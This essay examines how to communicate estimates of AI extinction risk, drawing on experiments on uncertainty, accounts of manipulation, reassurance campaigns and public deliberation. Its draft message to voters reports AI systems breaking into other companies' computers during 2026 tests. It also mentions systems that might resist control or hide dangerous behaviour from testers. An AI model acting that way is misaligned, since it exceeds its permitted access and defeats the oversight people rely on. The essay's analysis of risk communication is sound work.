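Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average effects across the first four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty.

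| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range around the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore reduces trust very little, and less than a vague sentence does. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent to the unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent made readers see the figure as less certain, but did not significantly reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" on its own had no clear effect on how certain the figure seemed, so writing "an estimated 10 per cent" is not enough to tell people that a number is uncertain.

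An estimate of the risk of AI extinction is a forecast, unlike a current unemployment figure. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, included forecasts in a study of 2,309 British adults early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range for future deaths did reduce trust in scientists. In their own experiments, no way of expressing uncertainty increased trust, so communicators should admit uncertainty because it exists, not to win people over.

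These results may not carry over to AI. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind it, but they tested only the direct kind. The death forecasts came from models that scientists had fitted to real deaths, and a range could express most of what the scientists did not know. With AI, the main uncertainty is whether anybody has good enough evidence to give a range. An honest communicator has to admit this uncertainty, and the experiments don't show how much that would reduce trust.

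### Comparisons with other risks

A comparison can make an unfamiliar number easier to grasp, but experts are poor at guessing which comparisons people will accept. In 1990, Emilie Roth, Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues tested 14 examples of risk comparisons that a well-known guide had ranked by acceptability. Four groups of people judged the examples, and their judgments did not correlate with the guide's ranking.

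The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority but gives no probability. Omitting one was probably sensible for a text that needed so many signatures. But some readers will infer that the three are equally probable, or that AI catastrophes have happened before, as pandemics have. The radon interviews show how easily people attribute a feature of one hazard to another.

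Comparing a disputed probability with a measured one can make the two look equally solid. About 40,000 of 340 million Americans die in road crashes each year, or roughly 0.12 per cent of the population over ten years. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over the same period would make an American more than 80 times as likely to die from AI as from a crash. The arithmetic is right, but officials measure the crash rate every year, while the extinction figure is one person's judgment. A game of chance is a safer comparison. "As likely as picking the one red ball from a bag of ten" conveys the size of the number without bringing in another hazard. It still needs a warning that the true chance of extinction from AI is unknown, unlike the chance of picking the red ball.

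### What "more than 10 per cent within the next decade" means

Evan Hubinger's one-sentence estimate leaves a careful reader with several things to settle before using it, including whose estimate it is. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the full post, which starts with what "we" believe, but the number is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's. Zeteo reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent reasonable on the BBC the next day. Hinton's opinion is informed, but it isn't a fully independent estimate because he was commenting on a figure already in the news.

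Hubinger's estimate covers only the death of everyone. It excludes a disaster that kills half of humanity and a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so Hubinger's estimate for catastrophic AI risk as a whole must be at least as high. The median of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers covered disempowerment as well as extinction and set no deadline, so Hubinger's number is further from the typical researcher's than a comparison of 10 with 5 suggests.

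The word "could" can also mislead. The CBS News headline gives a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to do it, which may be much higher than the chance that it does. Hubinger presumably meant the chance that it will, so a careful message would say "will".

The post doesn't mention what governments or companies do in the meantime. Maxwell's article added the condition "without proper safeguards", which changes the meaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance of good safeguards and that they would cut the risk to 2 per cent. If 10 per cent is the risk without safeguards, the overall risk is

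0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

If 10 per cent is the overall risk, the risk without safeguards must be 18 per cent. Somebody arguing for regulation would want to know which risk the 10 per cent describes, because safeguards would prevent 16 percentage points of risk if it is the overall risk and 8 if it is the risk without safeguards. Hubinger's wording suggests an overall estimate, but only Hubinger could confirm that.

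"More than 10 per cent" is also a minimum. Someone who believes 11 per cent and someone who believes 60 could both write it.

The decade runs to September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk h satisfies

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9,

so h is about 1.05 per cent. This is slightly more than a tenth of 10 per cent, because a catastrophe can occur in a later year only if none has occurred before.

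Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so a constant yearly rate is hard to believe, though it simplifies the arithmetic. If the risk doubled every year, a ten-year total of 10 per cent would mean about 0.01 per cent in the first year and 5 per cent in the tenth. A constant rate would greatly overstate the risk this year and understate it later, when there would be less time to do anything about it. A message should therefore give the ten-year figure and leave out the yearly one unless it explains the assumption behind it.

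### Averages and ranges

A communicator might prefer an average of many experts' estimates to one person's opinion, but an average hides the main finding when the experts belong to two camps. Suppose that five experts put the risk at 1 per cent and five put it at 19. The mean is 10, which none of them believes, and so is the median, which lies halfway between the two middle answers. If one more expert answers 1 per cent, the median falls to 1 while the mean falls only to about 9.

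The camps matter because they probably have different theories about AI. If one camp thinks that advanced systems will resist control and the other thinks that they will remain tools, new evidence should favour one of the two theories, and a well-informed person would end up near 19 percent or near 1 percent. AI researchers' actual answers are more spread out than this, but with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, they are still poorly summarised by a single figure. A report is more informative if it gives the number of low and high answers and the main reason for each.

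A range has to come with its source for a similar reason. A reader who sees only two numbers cannot tell what kind of range it is. Dario Amodei's "10 to 25 per cent" expresses one person's uncertainty. Kerr and colleagues showed people a similar range, 10 to 34 per cent, for the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care for COVID-19, but that range came from an analysis of patients. The range of estimates for AI catastrophe, from below 1 to 99 per cent, shows how far experts disagree, and some of the experts at each end are very sure of their answers.

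### A draft message

Waiting will not settle who is right. If someone finds a 10 per cent estimate and a 1 per cent estimate equally credible, and humanity survives the decade, that person should still give the higher estimate a credibility of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. A useful warning should therefore include evidence that could turn up sooner. Hubinger's post doesn't include any, so the draft below has suggested examples, and a real communicator should ask Hubinger for the real ones.

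The draft is for voters, and it includes an action they can take because frightening messages tend to work better when they offer one. Nobody has tested the draft. Before using it, a communicator should ask some readers whose estimate it gives, whether the estimate refers to today's chatbots, and why some experts disagree, and should then rewrite any passage they misunderstood.

> Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. This is one expert's personal judgment, and nobody can measure the chance because nothing like it has ever happened. Hubinger considers the risk from today's AI low and is worried about much more capable systems. Companies are trying to build AI that can improve itself, and he says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI far smarter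 than people pursues the goals its makers intend. In 2026, AI systems broke into other companies' computers during tests. Nobody died, but the break-ins show that developers do not always control what their systems do. Many experts think the danger is smaller. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, at any time in the future, at 5 per cent or less, though others put it far higher. Some expect people to stay in control of AI, and others doubt that anyone knows how to ensure that. The estimate should fall if independent testers find that developers can reliably detect and correct dangerous behaviour as systems become more capable, and rise if systems learn to hide such behaviour from the testers. Voters can ask their representatives to require independent safety tests before companies release more powerful systems. One letter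 is unlikely to change the law, but many might. People who think the danger is exaggerated can ask for the same tests, since the results might prove them right.

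## What separates legitimate warning from manipulation

A warning can be accurate and clear and still treat its audience unfairly. A campaign might describe a real danger truthfully but time its appeal so that people sign before they have thought about it. Critics who call this manipulation usually mean that the campaign exploits people's fear instead of informing it. The charge depends partly on an older dispute about whether the public's fears are mistakes or reflect something that experts miss.

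### Whether public fears are mistakes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the public's fears about risk are often mistaken. People judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, pay little attention to probability once an outcome frightens them, and become more extreme when they talk mostly to people who agree with them. Sunstein therefore wanted governments to leave much of risk regulation to experts who would weigh the costs and benefits of each rule and whom politicians could not easily pressure.

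Slovic has long argued that laypeople's judgments include values, such as fairness, that experts' estimates leave out. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that many supposedly irrational fears express people's ideas of a good society. Handing decisions to experts would then correct factual errors but also detach the law from those ideas. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) gives the example of gun control, arguing that people who favour equality and solidarity want stricter gun laws more because they abhor what guns stand for than because they expect fewer deaths. Being able to estimate those deaths gives a statistician no special competence to say what kind of society the law should favour.

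Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of people's limited rationality. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular views on that ground. Both sides seem partly right. A person who picks up a false belief about gun deaths from friends has made a mistake, whatever values the belief expresses, but correcting the belief does not refute those values.

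Kahan also concedes that some of these values are unjust. He suggests that some people support harsh drug laws because they want the law to mark drug users as deviant, and that a liberal state should not serve that wish even if most voters share it. He thinks the best defence of Sunstein may be that cost-benefit analysis eases such conflicts by avoiding the question of whose way of life is better. He says he is "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether that is good enough.

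Sunstein's proposal works best when experts have a reliable estimate, which they lack for AI. It also might not produce calmer policy, since his term "misfearing" covers the neglect of serious dangers as well as needless fear. Suppose delaying AI development costs $1 trillion and officials value each of eight billion lives at $1 million. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of a delay that precisely, so the answer would depend on which expert supplied the number. The public can reasonably want a say in choosing that expert.

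### Which features of a hazard are reasons

Some of the features that make people call a hazard risky are good reasons to object to it, and others are not.

| Feature | How it can be a reason | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | People may refuse a danger that others impose on them | It does not make the harm more likely |
| Unfair distribution | A few companies profit while everyone bears the risk | It does not make the harm more likely |
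| No personal control | People value power over their own lives | People may feel safer at the wheel than they are |
| Catastrophic potential | Humanity cannot recover from some losses | People may count the same deaths twice, once in the toll and again as dread |
| Newness and poor knowledge | Uncertainty is a reason to test a technology before relying on it | An unknown probability may be low |
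| Vividness | It is not a reason on its own | It can make an event seem likelier without any new evidence |

One way to tell legitimate warning from manipulation is to imagine that everyone knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe. People could still object that nobody had asked for their consent, and that a few shareholders would collect most of the profit. Someone who had feared AI only because of a frightening film would have no reason left to dispute the number. Because the objection about consent doesn't depend on the probability, even an expert who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should take it seriously.

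The distinction also limits what campaigners may do. A campaigner who quotes an inflated probability out of anger at AI companies turns a moral complaint into a forecast. Experts can then rebut the forecast and ignore the complaint, which may have been the better argument.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, begins by observing that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good arguments do that too, so the difference must lie in the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) compares several accounts of that difference, three of which are especially useful for judging warnings.

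*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making in ways they don't notice and couldn't easily discover. Susser and colleagues don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels openly help people to think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, although the benefit may justify it. The main problem with this account is that some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides nothing, and neither does a campaigner who tells parents that only bad parents would refuse to sign. Susser and colleagues suspect that such people are trying to hide their influence and failing, but the nagging teenager doesn't seem to be trying to hide anything.

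Another account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that produces faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the decision. This account explains how a message can mislead people without containing a false sentence. But philosophers disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. If a campaigner sincerely but wrongly believes AI will almost certainly kill everyone by 2030, and frightens people accordingly, it seems fair to say that the message misled people but the campaigner did not manipulate them.

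A third idea is that manipulation bypasses deliberation. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but almost nothing that campaigners do. If it covers every influence other than rational argument, it is too broad. For example, graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, yet they don't seem manipulative. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a more practical version, in which manipulators don't care whether their method reveals good reasons to the audience. A campaign that tests fifty messages and sends out whichever collects the most signatures, without asking why it works, would fit that description.

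None of these accounts covers every case, and some philosophers doubt that any definition could. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the accusation of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem.

### Four questions for a communicator

The accounts suggest four questions that a communicator can ask about a message before sending it:

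- Is it true as the audience will understand it?
- Could the audience learn how it works without spoiling its effect?
- Does the emotion it arouses fit the evidence?
- Would the communicator accept the same method from the other side?

A literally accurate sentence can fail the question about truth, because that question concerns what people take away. The question about disclosure helps us detect hidden influence. A doctor can say, "I'm showing you this picture because the statistics don't convey what the disease is like," and the picture will still work. A salesperson who said, "I'm telling you there are only two left because that makes people panic," would defeat the purpose of the tactic.

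Whether an emotion fits depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A patient can reasonably fear an operation with a 5 per cent chance of death. Since experts dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe, they will also dispute how much fear is fitting. Communicators can therefore present the evidence alongside the emotional material, so that people can judge for themselves whether the emotion fits.

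None of the three accounts requires holding both sides to the same standard, but one of the four questions covers it because people easily excuse in themselves what they condemn in opponents. Together, the four questions still don't reliably identify open pressure, such as shaming people who disagree, so a communicator has to watch for that separately.

A message that fails one of these tests might still be justified. Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may feel they are in the interrogator's position.

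But the interrogator knows that the bomb exists, and the terrorist has no right to keep its location secret. People disagree about how large the danger from AI is, and voters have a right to decide what their government does about it. If manipulation were acceptable whenever the stakes seemed high enough, it would also be acceptable for a developer who believes that delaying AI will cause millions of deaths by postponing cures for disease. Even where good consequences outweigh the wrong of manipulation, an honest method is better if one is available. Jacob Coxon's post spread widely without any obvious trickery, so honest warnings can attract attention.

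### A vivid story about extinction

A short film in which an AI system designs a virus that kills a family isn't manipulative just because it is emotional. Mass death is frightening, and a viewer who feels nothing about it has probably not understood it.

Viewers may mistake detail for probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

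A story about extinction depends on many events. If a plot has five steps and each has a 60 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole plot has only about an 8 per cent chance of happening (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). But extinction could also happen in ways that a film doesn't show, so the improbability of one plot is not evidence that the overall risk is low. Sceptics make this mistake when they ridicule a single scenario about killer robots and conclude that there is nothing to fear. A film can avoid misleading people by stating that it shows one imagined route among many.

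*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched, is a good precedent. The network followed it with a live discussion in which Carl Sagan, Henry Kissinger and others disagreed about nuclear policy, so viewers heard arguments on several sides soon after being frightened. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as an example of how to raise public interest in a danger, and point out that its audience knew about Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. The makers of an AI film have no such record to help them keep it realistic, so they have more reason to tell viewers which parts they invented.

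### Campaigning on jobs and children

Messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction in the Seismic Foundation's survey, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on those subjects, partly to reduce catastrophic risk. The case for this is strong. Every message leaves something out, and choosing concerns that an audience already has is a normal part of politics. Job losses and harm to children matter in themselves. Supporters of a law also don't need to share the same reasons for it. Sunstein called such arrangements "incompletely theorized agreements" and thought that societies depend on them. A parent and a researcher who fears extinction can both want independent safety tests, and a law requiring the tests would satisfy both.

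Trippenbach and colleagues add an argument from urgency, which is that lobbyists and officials decide an issue among themselves when the public pays little attention to it. Public searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot caused them to rise. On this view, campaigners who talk only about extinction leave the decision to the industry.

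Critics can answer that the need to choose a frame does not excuse every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train, where some bumping is inevitable, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Part of the campaign strategy is open to a similar objection. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that stories of suicide lead people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that relies on this effect relies on a false belief, so it would fail the question about truth even if every story were accurate. It could avoid the problem by saying how rare the cases are.

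The hidden motive is a separate problem. The political theorist Keith Dowding holds that in a healthy democracy, people should appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they themselves share. Campaigners who appeal to children's safety meet that standard if they care about it as well as extinction, but not if they would lose interest in children once the right law passed. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, which counts in their favour, but few parents who see an advertisement will have read the paper.

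Concealment can also defeat the campaign's purpose. Parents who joined to protect their children may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, and the campaigners would then have to explain why they want much more. Opponents could use the published strategy to argue that the concern for children was a pretence.

Trippenbach and colleagues justify the indirect approach partly by suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with messages about existential risk. The experiments on fear appeals give that claim little support. If people can think about extinction, a campaign can say, "We are worried about your children now, and we think the same lack of testing could one day end in a catastrophe." This message keeps most of the advantages of talking about familiar harms, and nobody who signs up because of it has reason to feel tricked.

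### Reassurance as a goal

People who want to calm the public have to answer the same questions. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) offers a framework for reducing the perceived threat of AI so that people will embrace it more confidently. Much of its advice would make AI safer, such as having developers monitor their systems and correct problems, and having governments pass and enforce laws. If people become less afraid because of such measures, their reassurance fits the evidence.

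Other parts of the framework are meant to change the perception itself. Hilliard and colleagues encourage individuals to look for more positive examples of AI, and advise companies to word their explanations carefully to avoid raising new privacy concerns. The advice on wording may only mean that companies should avoid causing confusion. But if a privacy notice plays down a real problem, the company could hardly tell readers that it chose the wording to keep them from worrying.

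Hilliard and colleagues call the threat of AI taking over "low", citing estimates of 3 and 0.38 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. If a takeover killed all eight billion people, those estimates would imply about 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. An engineer who found that a bridge had such odds of collapse would close it. The estimates may be too high, but anyone who accepts them cannot reasonably use them to reassure people.

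The main objection to the framework is that it treats a positive view of AI as the goal, when an honest effort to inform people has to allow for the possibility that they will end up more worried. If campaigners published a framework for increasing the perceived threat of AI so that people would reject it, and advised individuals to look for more negative examples, AI companies would call it propaganda. Two of the paper's three authors work at Holistic AI, which sells services for managing AI risks. They list this affiliation in the paper but declare no conflict of interest. The company could profit from both public confidence in AI and worry about it, so its interest doesn't clearly favour either side.

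### Keeping quiet to prevent panic

Disaster researchers have found since the 1950s that panic, meaning wild flight in which people abandon others, is rare. Yet some people who know of a danger may say nothing because they expect a panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who pioneered this research, distinguished panic from fear. Someone who runs from a burning building is afraid but is acting sensibly.

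The evidence comes largely from interviews with survivors. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues studied several emergencies, including the London bombings of 2005, and found that strangers often helped one another and waited their turn to leave. In 1977, staff at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky tried to put out a fire before warning the guests, and 165 people died. The sociologist Norris Johnson found little sign of ruthless competition to escape. The lost time did far more harm than an early warning would have done. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess later used the phrase "elite panic" partly to describe officials' exaggerated fear of how the public will behave.

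A warning can produce a larger reaction than its author intended. During the Three Mile Island accident, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 144,000 people left the area, far more than he had advised to go. Most of them left calmly, so this was not a panic.

Burning buildings are also a poor model for AI catastrophe, which has no exit to run for and may be years away. Bank runs may be a better comparison. Each depositor who withdraws money after a rumour acts sensibly, but together they can ruin a sound bank. A false report that a company had lost control of an AI system could similarly lead investors and governments to rush into harmful decisions. That is a good reason to take a few hours to check the report, but not to hide a danger once it is confirmed.

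Silence usually fails the question about truth as well, because people assume that a company would tell them if it had found something seriously wrong. It also fails the question about disclosure, because a company can't disclose that it is withholding a warning without giving the warning. One important exception is a delay under a policy announced in advance. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell only the software's maker at first, and commonly allow about 90 days for a fix before they publish. They can state that policy without revealing the flaw. An AI company could likewise announce that it will delay publishing details that would help someone build a weapon, and say who outside the company will review each delay.

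### An insider's personal estimate

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction passes most of these tests. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", did not hide the purpose of the post, and presumably believed the number. A sceptic inside an AI company could publish an estimate of 0.1 per cent in the same way.

The problem is how people understood the number. A senior researcher's estimate can act as an anchor, pulling other people's estimates towards it even if they know it is a guess. Headlines also left out the caveat that current models pose little risk. Hubinger isn't to blame for every misleading headline, but an insider who sees a misunderstanding spread to millions of people has some duty to correct it. That duty is strongest when the mistake helps the insider's cause, because that is when the insider is most tempted to leave it alone.

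### Hazard and outrage

The American consultant Peter Sandman summed up much of the research on risk perception in the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". By "hazard" he meant roughly what a technical expert would calculate. "Outrage" covers the other things that upset people, such as a lack of consent, unfairness, and secretive or arrogant managers. According to Sandman, the correlation between how much harm a risk does and how much it upsets people is about 0.2, which would mean that harm accounts for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in how upset people are.

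The formula is a slogan rather than an equation, because deaths and anger have no common unit. It is useful because it treats outrage as part of the risk instead of as a failure to understand the risk. When the hazard is low and outrage is high, Sandman recommended "outrage management" to calm people. When the hazard is high and outrage is low, he recommended "precaution advocacy" to alarm them. When both are high, he advised helping frightened people cope.

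Sandman's formula is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because people disagree about how large the hazard is. A developer who thinks it is small will use his advice on calming people, and a campaigner who thinks it is large will use his advice on alarming them. Both can follow the advice faithfully, and the formula doesn't help the public decide which of them is right.

Sandman advised companies to calm people by admitting past misconduct, acknowledging current problems and sharing control. Critics accused him of helping polluters wear down their opponents. Whether the criticism is fair in a given case depends on what the company changes. If neighbours are angry because they have no say over a plant, giving them power to stop it removes the reason for their anger. An apology may calm them even though they still have no say.

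A campaigner can legitimately stir up outrage that a few companies are taking risks with everyone's lives, because that is a reason to object. It would be misleading to use people's resentment of a wealthy chief executive to make extinction seem more likely. The executive's wealth or arrogance may be relevant to whether they should run an AI company, but it is hardly evidence about whether engineers can control an AI system.

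### Deciding with the public

In the approaches described so far, the communicator decides what to say and the audience only receives it. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, proposed an "analytic-deliberative process" in which the people affected help decide what experts study. Officials, experts and affected people first discuss what the decision is and which harms matter. Analysts then study those harms and report back, and the discussion may raise new questions for them. The committee wanted the science to be accurate, but also to be "the right science", meaning research that answers the questions people have.

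For AI, experts might begin by estimating the chance of extinction. Members of the public might reply that they care just as much about losing control of their government to machines, even if nobody dies. The analysts would then have to study that outcome too. Participants can also question experts who disagree with each other, which makes it harder for any one speaker to mislead them. But the organisers choose the experts, the reading material and the wording of the question, so they have many ways to steer the result.

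Belgium tried a version of public deliberation in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends to discuss how the EU should approach AI, and sent their recommendations to policymakers. They had time to hear from specialists and talk to one another before giving their views, unlike respondents to an opinion poll.

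The panel had only 60 members, so even if they had been a perfect random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The sample was probably also skewed towards people interested in AI, because members had to give up three weekends to discuss it. The panel's recommendations were not binding, and its members had little chance to change the EU's main AI law, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024 while the panel was still under way. An AI catastrophe would also affect people in every country, and a panel from one country cannot consent to that risk for everyone else.

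A panel on catastrophic risk could correct some of these faults. People who expect a catastrophe and people who don't could each choose some of the speakers and approve the reading material. The organisers could survey a similar group that did not take part, to see how far the discussion changed people's minds. They could hold the panel before the government decides, and the government could promise to answer each recommendation in public and give reasons for any it rejects.
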